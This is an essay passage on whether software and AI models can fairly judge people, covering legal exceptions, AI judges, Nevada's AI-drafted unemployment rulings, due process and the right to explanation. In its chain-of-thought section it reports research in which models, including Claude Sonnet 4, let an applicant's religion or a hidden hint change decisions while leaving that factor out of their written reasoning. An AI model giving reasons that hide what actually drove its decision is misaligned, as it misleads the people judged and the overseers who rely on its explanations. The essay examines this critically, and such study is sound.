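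Under the proposed right, the agency would have to consider that a wrong refusal could cost someone their home, and then whether a bank balance is enough evidence to refuse them. The uncertainty is mostly epistemic, because asking applicants whether they can access the money would remove much of it. The agency therefore shouldn't refuse anyone without asking, even applicants it would be correct to refuse. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker can violate the right without making a mistake. If a court decided sentences by flipping a coin, some would be correct by chance, but the method would still be unacceptable. It also follows that a mistake does not always violate the right, and that people can't overturn a decision just by declaring themselves exceptions.

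Cen and Raghavan would settle disputes with a procedure borrowed from American employment discrimination law. The applicant first shows that the agency skipped one of the steps or carried it out badly. The agency may answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The applicant can still win by proposing an alternative that avoids both problems, which here might be adding a question to the form.

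Huq would add the extra question straight away. He argues that if a model lacks a relevant input, the right response is to improve the model, because correcting cases one at a time helps to keep a bad system in place. Adding the question would help all 200 at once. But somebody has to notice that it is needed, and in this example the person most likely to point this out is a refused applicant who explains about her account. Even after the agency adds the question, some other fact that nobody thought of will matter to somebody else.

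More information can't always justify a decision. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. However much the official knew about the baby, too much would still depend on future events and choices. This is close to Eidelson's point about autonomy, restated in terms of uncertainty, and it would rule out human predictions as well as automated ones. American law recognises something similar for the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because the sentencer must consider the individual's character and record and the circumstances of the offence.

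The fourth step is less helpful when every option could seriously harm someone. Social workers do terrible harm if they wrongly leave a child with a violent father or take a child away from a safe home, so telling them to choose the less harmful option doesn't settle much. An earlier draft, *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022), lets decision-makers consider the effects on other people but leaves the weighing to them.

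### Equity and mercy

Suppose the agency's rules had counted all savings, including money the applicant couldn't reach. The software's 160 refusals would then have been correct under the rules, and the applicants would have had to appeal to equity instead of claiming a mistake. Equity means departing from a rule in a case where it gives an unjust result. Aristotle gave the classic explanation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, so cases arise that the lawmaker did not foresee, and a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done.

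Mercy is leniency, out of compassion, towards someone who can't argue that the rule gets their case wrong. A man who knowingly claimed benefits he wasn't owed, and spent them on his daughter's funeral, might ask the agency not to prosecute. He is asking for mercy, because the law against fraud is meant to cover what he did.

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reports a widespread fear, described by the British judge Lord Sales, that AI can exercise neither equity nor mercy. Equity seems to require understanding what a rule is for, so that the judge can see why an unexpected fact matters. Mercy seems to require someone who can be moved. Human Rights Watch maintains that compassion, empathy and lived experience are as essential to fair judgment as calculating risk. Designers could program a shorter sentence for every defendant with a terminal illness, which might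 be humane. But any dying defendant could then claim it, so it would be a milder law, and applying it would not be an act of mercy.

Kant saw little place for equity or mercy in a court. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard". His example was a servant whose employer pays the agreed wage at the end of the year, after the currency has lost value. The servant has a fair grievance, but Kant thought no court could act on it, because the contract didn't provide for the loss and the judge would have nothing definite to apply. He objected more strongly to mercy for criminals. He thought a ruler might forgive crimes against himself, but that pardoning a crime against someone else was the greatest injustice. Tasioulas, who defends a strong role for both values in court, notes that Bentham and Hegel broadly shared Kant's scepticism.

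On Kant's view, software that never bends a rule has a virtue that human judges often lack. Huq makes a related point about equity, arguing that when lawmakers choose a fixed rule over a flexible standard, they have already decided that unexpected facts don't matter. This is convincing for a speed limit but less so for the savings limit, since whoever wrote it probably never thought about frozen accounts and so never decided to ignore them. The case against mercy is stronger, because pardons have often gone to people with powerful friends. Huq likewise warns that giving officials more room for empathy gives them more room for bias.

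Huq's main objection to relying on mercy is that it is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it and it makes a poor foundation for any right. But someone with no right to a favourable answer may still have a right to have the request considered. Nobody is entitled to a particular job either, yet an applicant can fairly complain if the employer throws her application away unread. Similarly, a prisoner might claim that someone with the power to show mercy should consider his plea. Huq notes that officials can sometimes still show mercy after an algorithm has decided, so this claim doesn't require a human to make the first decision.

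### If software can read the letter

Much of the case for exceptions assumes that software has fixed inputs. Cen and Raghavan say that most data-driven rules, if not all, cannot account for a feature missing from their training data, whereas a judge who learns halfway through a case that the defendant has dependents can reconsider. A language model, by contrast, can read an applicant's letter about a frozen account, connect it with the purpose of the savings limit and recommend payment, even though nobody created a field for frozen accounts. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that AI has changed dramatically since Huq wrote in 2020. This change strengthens his claim that machines can use individual evidence.

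So it is now hard to maintain that only a person can recognize when a rule gives the wrong result in a particular case. It is less clear that a model can do so reliably. It may do better with hardships that are common in its training text than with unusual ones, which would be a problem because the cases that need exceptions are often unusual. An agency could test for this by changing one decisive fact in a letter and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should.

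Using one algorithm widely adds a further risk. Cen and Raghavan observe that people make different mistakes, so a job applicant whom one employer underrates may impress the next, but a popular hiring algorithm can reject the same person repeatedly. If every agency in a country used the same language model, an applicant whose letter it misread would have nowhere else to try. Using several different models would reduce this risk, as would having a few officials who were willing to disagree with the models' outputs.

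Equity also requires the authority to make exceptions. A model instructed to apply the savings limit strictly is no more use to the applicant than a sympathetic clerk who can't change the result. The agency could let the model make exceptions, but it would then be giving software the power to set aside rules, which legislatures usually reserve for courts and senior officials. A model's skill at reading letters is not enough to settle who should have that power.

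Mercy depends even less on reading ability. A language model can recommend leniency and give moving reasons for it, and a defendant who mainly wants a shorter sentence may not care where the leniency came from. But *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) argues that duties of respect belong to the people who design and use AI systems, not to the systems. If the same is true of mercy, any leniency from the software is a policy set by people who have never heard of the defendant, and it would not satisfy a prisoner who wants someone to consider how he has changed since his crime.

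## Does the rule of law require judges who can answer for their decisions?

If the rule of law requires judges who can answer for their decisions, software might be unfit to judge people even if it reads letters well and applies the law correctly. The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), thinks the rule of law does not require this. He argues that if a program regularly writes opinions that experts find convincing, we should in principle accept it as a judge, regardless of how it works inside.

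### Judging by results

Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and about ten judges of average ability write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because courts can't fill every post with them.

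Volokh uses persuasion as the criterion because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer. If an opinion persuades a panel member, she has concluded that its result is legally right, and he sees no sense in her adding that the program that wrote it is bad at judging. To test findings of fact, he would instead use recorded testimony from cases where the testers already know the truth. He also accepts that the United States would have to amend its Constitution before programs could replace most federal judges.

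Tasioulas groups Volokh with the British legal writer Richard Susskind, who recommends "outcome-thinking" in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). Susskind asks whether machines, using their own capabilities, can make decisions at least as good as those of human judges. He calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine can do human work only by copying how humans do it.

Law professors have since taken part in a contest similar to Volokh's. Stanford University (2026) describes an experiment in which they wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, answered them, and then compared anonymous answers from colleagues and AI systems. The abstract on TaxProf Blog gives the results for 16 professors and 2,918 comparisons. The professors preferred the AI answers 75 per cent of the time on average, and flagged 3.5 per cent of them as harmful, against 12 per cent of their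 colleagues' answers. An answer to a student doesn't bind anyone, but the experiment makes Volokh's contest more plausible.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, gives more reason for caution. The quality of a model's legal reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. The court may have decided some cases wrongly, and Volokh asks whether the panel accepts the result, not whether it admires the writing. Still, a panel that relied on the quality of the reasoning could easily approve the wrong result.

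### Conforming and complying

A van that can't go faster than 50 mph will never break a 60 mph speed limit. Its driver conforms to the limit, but he complies with it only if the limit is part of the reason he drives as he does. Tasioulas applies this distinction to judges. A judge's decision conforms to the law if the law requires or allows it, and the judge complies with the law if it guides her to that decision.

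Volokh thinks conformity to the rules is enough, writing that "rule-following is as rule-following does." He imagines Judge Hal, a program that applies legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and checks them against precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade a panel more often than Hal's, Volokh prefers Robby.

Tasioulas begins his reply with the purpose of the rule of law, which he thinks is mainly to serve rational autonomy. When laws are public, clear and stable, people can take them into account in their own decisions. A worker can find out before she resigns whether she would still qualify for unemployment benefit. Knowing this would be of little use to her if officials then decided by some other standard, so the rule of law also requires congruence between the law and what officials do.

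So far, though, the argument requires only that decisions conform to the law. The worker's plans succeed if she gets the benefit the law promised, whatever led the official to award it. To show that the process can matter too, Tasioulas gives the example of choosing a life partner, which most people want to do themselves even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. But that is a choice about one's own life. A litigant never makes the judge's decision, so the example shows that process sometimes matters, but not that it matters in court.

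His better argument is that compliance makes conformity more than a coincidence. He mentions an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow. It may have been right nearly every time, but it would probably have misclassified a wolf in a meadow. A program that relies on features that merely tend to accompany lawful outcomes could fail in the same way in an unusual case. If the law itself guides officials, the worker can predict what they will do even when her case is the first of its kind.

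All of this is still about results, so Volokh could accept it and add some unusual cases to his contest. He disagrees with Tasioulas about whether a decision should also engage the judged person's ability to reason, even if doing so makes no difference to the result.

### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and rush off to the next patient. The free doctor studies the illness, learns from the patient and his friends, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes only with the patient's consent. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should have preambles explaining their purpose.

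Tasioulas compares a machine-learning system trained on many past cases to the slave doctor, whose prescriptions may be right but who does not make the patient a partner in the treatment.

His argument grew out of a lecture he gave in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Language models don't fit either of Plato's doctors. Like the free doctor, they explain, respond to what the patient says and answer follow-up questions. But they learned to do this from an enormous number of examples, and their explanations may have little to do with what produced the prescription.

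### Four questions about an explanation

Tasioulas argues that machine judges fall short in explainability, answerability and reciprocity. On explainability, he first asks whether an explanation exists and is available. A company may keep it secret to protect its product, or an agency may do so to stop people from gaming the system. With deep learning, even the engineers may not know why the system reached a particular result. A language model will write an explanation when asked, but nobody can yet fully trace the computation that produced its decision.

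He then asks whether ordinary people could understand the explanation. An account of the computation would baffle nearly everyone, but the model's text would be easy to understand, since a model can put a ruling into plain words, translate it and answer questions about it at any hour.

An explanation must also justify the decision. Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. These may support a forecast, but no judge could give them as grounds for ruling against someone. Language models at least offer the right kind of reasons, because they cite legal provisions and apply them to the evidence. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a subtler doubt raised by the law professor Eric Posner. Models learn from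 the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what moves judges, so their justifications may be very lawyerly and too rigid.

Finally, Tasioulas asks whether the stated reasons caused the decision. Volokh says they needn't have. His AI judge would choose the result it can explain most persuasively, and he doesn't ask for a true account of how it reached that result. Tasioulas thinks that a justification written afterwards, with no influence on the outcome, may be only "fool's gold". The Australian judge Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, says many judges share the intuition that judging means reasoning towards a conclusion, not back from it.

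### Do a model's reasons produce its answers?

Researchers can test this in language models, many of which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for this reasoning to be faithful. For a benefit claim, the written reasoning would have to determine the verdict, include everything in the file that affected the verdict, and actually be used by the model. The last condition rules out rationalisation, where the model reaches the verdict directly from the file and writes reasoning that happens to fit.

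Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. They gave seven models applications for jobs, loans and university places, in paired versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They counted how often the decision changed and in which direction. They classed a factor as unverbalised if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

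Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached different decisions on two loan applications with identical finances because of a single sentence about religion. It treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and it did not give religion as a reason in either. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

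Either explanation would have done well on Tasioulas's first three questions. The refused applicant would have received clear financial reasons of the kind lenders often give, and couldn't have discovered from them that her religion made the difference. The effect is small and newer models may do better, but nobody could tell from a single letter whether it was affected.

Other research is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. In other experiments it cites, models frequently based their answers on a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning.

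Volokh replies that people are much the same. We often can't say why we believed one witness and not another, and he cites evidence that judges' feelings about litigants affect their rulings in ways the law doesn't authorise. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a study in which Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, applied precedent correctly and was less influenced by sympathy for the defendant than real judges were. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) compares what models do with the fast, intuitive thinking people rely on every day.

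Machine reasons are also easier to test. An agency can rerun the same file with the applicant's religion changed, which nobody can do with a judge who has already heard the case. *Position* (2026) suggests using such tests in training, so that if a model's explanation lists a fact as decisive, changing that fact changes the model's answer.

Tasioulas answers that with human judges it is at least possible for a decision to follow from the law, which gives people something to hope for. That hope does little to help someone with a bad judge. A stronger answer is that having to write reasons can change a judge's decision. She sometimes finds that the evidence doesn't support the opinion she had planned to write, and she changes her mind. She loses this check if a machine writes the opinion, even if she still signs it.

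### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Someone who appeals a decision on unemployment benefits in Nevada gets a hearing before a referee, a state employee who takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling. The state hired Google to build a tool that drafts these rulings. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the hearings take place on Zoom. The tool compares a transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which the referee verifies.

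The details come from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published in March 2026. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, but the referee's review can add 10 to 30 minutes. The contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten, and the agency wants a slightly higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The agency says it has fixed both problems. Claimants don't have to consent. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in the same publication, the tool is now in use and nobody can opt out.

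If the state's own staff considered 90 per cent of the drafts right, they would still consider 100 of every 1,000 wrong, and the referees would have to catch them. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2025) repeats experts' warning that some mistakes could be permanent, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. He also notes that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

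Whether Nevada's rulings are human decisions depends on whether the referee forms a view at the hearing and uses the draft to save typing, or waits for the draft and signs it if she finds nothing obviously wrong. The claimant cannot tell from the signature which she did.

Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, so it isn't obvious why a machine's draft should be worse. Pasquale first answers that a clerk applies the law to a world she has experienced, while generative AI only predicts the next fragment of text. This is true of how models produce text, but we can infer little from it about the quality of their legal work.

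His second answer concerns the official. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a statute required a minister to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but the minister relied on a summary. The judges said he had to apply his own mind to the representations themselves. Otherwise, as Justice Kiefel put it, he would be considering "someone else's view of them". This objection would apply even to a summary by a brilliant clerk, so better software would not remove it.

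The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira goes further, arguing in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) that a court's authority depends on a justification that a human judge has written and can defend. Requiring the judge to write it seems too strict, since that would also rule out clerks' drafts. It is more sensible to require only that the judge be able to defend the reasons. A Nevada referee who could explain the ruling to the claimant without the draft in front of her would have made its reasons her own.

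### Who answers for the decision?

Tasioulas thinks a program would lack answerability even if its reasons were clear, legally sound and faithful. Answerability is the ability to take responsibility for a decision and justify it to the person judged. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to this particular decision as the one the law supports. People can hold her to these commitments because she made them. In his view, nobody can hold a program to a commitment, because it can't reflect on whether to commit itself to anything.

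Volokh thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only because they lead to fair and sound results, and that testing could ensure a program produces such results too. Tasioulas points out that a litigant may value having a judge who takes responsibility, even after losing and thinking the decision badly wrong. This suggests people want more than a favourable result, but it doesn't quite refute Volokh, who could reply that people have learned to associate responsible judges with good decisions.

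Judges also answer for their decisions only in limited ways. Volokh observes that most judges decline to discuss their past rulings. They answer for them mainly by giving written reasons and being subject to appeal, and a legislature could require written reasons and allow appeals for machine rulings too.

If a referee wrongly decides that a claimant lied, the claimant can tell her, "You didn't believe me, and you should have." The referee may reject the complaint, but he has made it to the person who disbelieved him. If a program made the finding, nobody disbelieved him, and he can complain only that the system malfunctioned.

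Supporters of machine judges reply that people remain answerable, because people selected the training data and the type of model and decided to use the system for these cases. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but he thinks their responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. A judge answers to a particular person for a particular decision, while they answer to everyone affected for a system whose individual decisions they often didn't anticipate. The head of Nevada's agency can explain why the state bought the tool and how often its drafts are correct, but those explanations don't cover why a claimant's account of being fired was rejected.

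This difference matters less when the law leaves no room for judgment. If a legislature sets an income limit and software applies it, the legislature made the important choice, and an official applying the limit by hand could justify the decision only by citing the statute. The difference matters more when the decision requires judgment, such as whether a worker had good reason to quit.

An agency might try to meet the objection by naming an official to answer for each machine ruling. If she studies the case and can change the result, she is making a human decision. Otherwise, like an insurer paying for an accident, she can accept liability for the ruling but can't explain why it was made.

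### Reciprocity and juries

Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that officials and citizens recognise each other as able to reason, and use that ability under the same law. Citizens use their understanding of the law to guide what they do, and judges use theirs to assess what citizens have done. Whether the judge must also be someone who could stand trial under that law is a separate question, about role reversibility. In a trial, the parties argue that they kept to the law, and the judge's reasons show that she has considered their arguments. A language model can reply to every argument, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy judge, but Tasioulas would object that it never decided to let the law guide it, as the judge did and as the parties are expected to do.

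Juries are a problem for this account. Stern points out that they give no reasons and that nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. They therefore lack the explainability and reciprocity that Tasioulas considers central, and the accountability that comes from giving reasons, yet the public accepts them. Stern suggests that the real difficulty with automated decisions may be that they lack any human and moral framework. Tasioulas, by contrast, thinks juries widen reciprocity, because ordinary citizens take part in judging.

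If Stern is right, machines that explained their decisions better would not be much more acceptable as judges. But juries have safeguards that partly make up for not giving reasons. They hear the evidence in open court, and a conviction usually needs all or nearly all of them to agree. A benefits referee works alone and often in private, so her written reasons are a more important safeguard.

### How much should answerability count?

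Tasioulas leaves open how much weight these values deserve against accuracy, speed and cost. He accepts that reciprocity may be worth little or nothing if decisions systematically depart from the law or the law is grossly unjust, and he expects the right balance to vary from one use to another. Answerable judges are of little use to people whose cases are never heard, and Tasioulas acknowledges that people lose out under the present system. He cites OECD research that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and a backlog of 100 million cases in Brazil.

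Stern notes that where governments pressure courts, a judge's stated reasons may leave out some of what led to her decision, which makes software look better by comparison. But the same governments could influence the software's design.

Tasioulas warns that people who stop making real decisions may lose the skill of judging, and would then be less able to tell when the machines were getting the law wrong. Volokh should take this seriously even on his own terms, because his contest needs a panel of experienced judges.

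Pasquale would let software decide simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, if the applicant can promptly appeal to a person. This is a reasonable starting point, but he thinks few administrative decisions qualify. Unemployment appeals do not, because someone's rent may depend on the result and the referee may have to decide whom to believe. Nevada's tool saves time mainly by working out the reasons for a ruling, but doing that work prepares a referee to answer for the ruling. The state could have referees record their own conclusion and the main reason for it before they open the tool's draft, which would still save some time.

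## Does a fair hearing require a judge who could stand in your place?

Nevada's claimants still tell their side to a referee before the software drafts a ruling. If software could predict the correct ruling from the documents alone, listening to the claimant would no longer improve the result, and the state could save money by ending the hearings. Some legal theorists think the claimant would still lose something important. They disagree about what it is, and only some of their answers require a human judge.

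### From Goldberg to Mathews

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this entitled welfare recipients to a hearing before the state cut off their payments. New York City had let them object in writing but not in person. Justice William Brennan thought written objections were unrealistic for people with little schooling, and added that someone who speaks to an official can adapt her argument to whatever seems to trouble him. The Court also required the official to be impartial and give reasons.

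Six years later the Court drew back. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He could have a hearing, with full back pay if he won, but only after the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court approved this arrangement after weighing three factors: how much the person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the government's interests, including cost. The majority thought medical reports settled most disability cases, so talking to the claimant beforehand would add little. Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

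The Court put no numbers on its factors, but a hypothetical example shows how better software could weaken the case for hearings. Suppose an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits a year, 400 of them wrongly. A hearing before each termination would cost $500, and the hearings would prevent half the mistakes. The agency would spend $5 million to prevent 200 wrongful terminations, or $25,000 for each. If better software cut the mistakes to 40, the same hearings would prevent only 20, at $250,000 each. By this measure, the case for hearings would be ten times weaker, even though each person cut off would still have as much to lose and to say.

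In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process. Under the Court's three factors, a judge weighs the benefits of a hearing, but the only benefit that counts is preventing mistakes.

### Mashaw's dignitary theory

A dignitary theory of due process holds that the state owes people certain procedures out of respect for them, not only to prevent mistakes. Mashaw argued that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that denying them the chance denies their self-worth.

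Cass (1986) reviews *Due Process in the Administrative State*, the book in which Mashaw worked out the theory. Mashaw starts from what people need to act as moral agents and respect themselves. Officials help provide this when they are open, rational and consistent, let people take part, and leave them some privacy. Accuracy also matters, because nobody can plan a life around decisions that ignore the facts.

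Mashaw admitted that the theory does not produce firm rights. A claimant who wants a hearing can appeal to respect, but so can the voters whose representatives decided against hearings, since majority rule also treats people as equals. Mashaw found no obvious way to weigh the two kinds of respect. Cass thinks the book is least successful where Mashaw tries to turn the theory into workable rules for judges.

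The theory is also less favourable to human judges than it sounds. Mashaw's main point is that state power must not "subject any person to the will of another", and his safeguards are consent and general, impersonal rules. A caseworker with wide discretion can impose her will on a claimant, whereas software that applies a published income limit has no will of its own, although whoever controls it does.

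California's courts have come closer to requiring that a person hear the case. In *People v. Ramirez* (1979), the state's Supreme Court added a dignitary interest to the factors that judges weigh. This covers people's interest in telling their side "before a responsible governmental official". But Tosdal (2011), in *Preserving Dignity in Due Process*, found that the state's courts had applied the dignitary interest haphazardly, partly because the Supreme Court's guidance was unclear.

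Waldron gives a simpler reason for hearings in "The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure" (2011). He contrasts applying a law to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has a point of view on her own conduct and can explain herself, so a court that ignores this treats her like the animal or the house, even if it gets everything else right.

The result still matters. A hearing can be worth having even if it does not change the decision, but only if it could have. A parole board that has already typed its refusal, for example, does not show a prisoner respect by letting him talk for twenty minutes.

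### Huq's case against participation

Huq doubts that an interest in taking part, apart from any effect on the result, can justify a right to a human decision. He treats existing law as a rough guide to how much weight people give that interest, and finds that it is often little. American defendants have a constitutional right to choose their lawyer, but after that the lawyer does most of the talking. Those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep the judge at a distance. Nobody can demand an individual hearing about a statute or a general regulation, however badly it affects them.

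The example of the lawyer gives Huq's argument less support than it needs. A lawyer speaks in the defendant's place, but she still speaks to a judge or jury. People's willingness to send a representative is weak evidence that they would accept having no human judge.

The rule about legislation comes from two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Court held that they were entitled to argue their case in person. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court let the state raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent without giving the owners a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects so many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it. That power does little for someone whom an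 official has singled out. A person accused of hiding her savings, for example, needs to answer the accusation before the next election. The law therefore denies people a personal hearing mainly where they have another way to take part. Most automated decisions about individuals are more like the paving charge than the general increase.

Huq also observes that people find courts confusing. A defendant with little education may understand a criminal trial no better than he would understand an algorithm, yet Huq sees no movement to simplify trials for its own sake. If people want an explanation of a program's decision, he adds, another program may explain it better than an official could. Without the demand for an explanation, only the wish for a human listener remains, and Huq suspects that this preference will pass.

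His strongest opponent is the British legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who wrote in 1998 that people exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens by taking part in a hearing, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance rests on this. When a court orders a tenant out of her home, it expects her to accept the order as binding, not just to give in because the bailiffs are stronger. On Allan's view, the court is entitled to expect this only if it has first treated her as someone whose judgment of the matter counts.

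In a footnote, Huq says he is not sure he has a complete response to Allan. If Allan means that a state is legitimate only when people take part personally in its decisions, then examples of courts and legislatures denying participation cannot refute him, because he could answer that those practices are illegitimate too. Huq has no full theory of legitimacy to set against Allan's, and says only that he does not find the idea compelling as a general matter.

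He is candid in stopping there, but it leaves a large gap in his case. Allan leaves a gap too, explaining why the tenant must be able to answer the charge against her but saying less about who must listen.

### Josef K. and the right to an explanation

Bafflement in court may be a reason to complain about courts, and not a reason to put up with baffling software. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officers arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday, nobody ever tells him the charge, and he dies at the hands of two executioners a year later. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), uses his story to identify an interest that she calls informed self-advocacy, which roughly means being able to act for yourself within an institution. It consists of three abilities:

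- **Representation** means putting your interests and values to the people who make the rules.
- **Agency** means looking ahead and adjusting what you do to the rules.
- **Accountability** means looking back and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected.

Josef K. has none of these. Vredenburgh argues that people need them in hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and most employers. Those in charge may abuse their power or not know how their rules affect people. She thinks an explanation is necessary to protect the interest, and that the burden of providing one is tolerable.

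To contest a decision, people need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it to them. To plan ahead, they need a causal explanation of what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying loans on time.

Bare evidence is often not enough to tell whether a decision was fair. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. They could not tell from the word "red" alone whether the test measured anything relevant to the job.

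Explanations also have to be usable. Almost no one could understand a complete account of a complex model, a short one might leave out what mattered, and a personal one for every applicant would cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. Her example is an Australian program used to accuse welfare claimants of owing the government money. It spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Imagine a seasonal worker who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The program would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. A sentence explaining the averaging would be enough for her to contest the debt without seeing the code.

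The method suits a simple formula better than a neural network. A general description of a complicated model is only approximate, so if an applicant was refused because of something the description omits, she would get a clear explanation that did not fit her case. The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation.

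Even if Vredenburgh is right, her argument does not favour human judges. She says herself that it applies to any opaque bureaucracy. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. met human officials at every stage, and a program that gave him the charge, the rule being applied and instructions for appealing would have helped him more than any of them did.

### Trading places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, are more concerned with who does the judging. They expect the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes to weaken as technology improves, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines judged better. They find it in democratic equality, arguing that whoever decides about others in a democracy should be open to the effects of such decisions in turn. They call this role reversibility. A judge should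 be able to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the judgment then becomes part of how citizens govern themselves.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model is the criminal jury. A court summons a dozen people from the community, gives them power over a neighbour for a few days, and sends them home to live under the same law. A juror who convicts a man of drunk driving in March could be a defendant herself in June, judged by someone like him. The two scholars think this possibility of changing places explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim it is why juries came into being.

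Role reversibility also helps explain why the public accepts juries even though they give no reasons, a puzzle that Stern raised. A defendant may tolerate an unexplained verdict from twelve people who share his position under the law more readily than one from a permanent official. Role reversibility also completes Allan's argument by identifying who should hear the citizen. If her duty to obey the law depends on her standing as an equal, it makes sense that she should answer to other people who have the same duty.

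### Judges who will never be in the dock

Many judges will never face what the people before them face. A judge with a good salary and a paid-off house is unlikely to face eviction. A sixty-year-old judge can't be a defendant in juvenile court. A male judge may rule on whether an employer must accommodate a pregnant worker. Immigration is the hardest example. American immigration judges are citizens, so the law doesn't allow the government to deport them.

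Defenders of role reversibility could say that the judge need only be subject to the same general body of law. The comfortable judge in the eviction case meets this condition, since only her money protects her from eviction, but the immigration judge does not. Defenders could instead appeal to luck, since the immigration judge might have been born in Honduras. Every human judge meets that condition, but only because it doesn't require her to face any actual risk. Role reversibility then depends entirely on whether the judge bothers to imagine herself in the other person's place, and some judges don't.

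It seems better to treat role reversibility as a standard for whole institutions. It would then forbid a society in which one group always judges and another is always judged. Juries drawn from the whole community do well by this standard. A bench recruited only from rich families does badly, even if its members are kind. Immigration courts also do badly, but that may be a fair criticism of them rather than a reason to abandon the standard.

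Software creates a difficulty even for this version. The engineers who build a benefits system, the officials who buy it and the legislators who authorise it are all subject to the law, and any of them could one day need benefits, so they could trade places with the people whose claims it decides. But they did their part before the claimant applied. No one looks at her case, so no one is in a position to think "there but for the grace of God go I" when it is decided.

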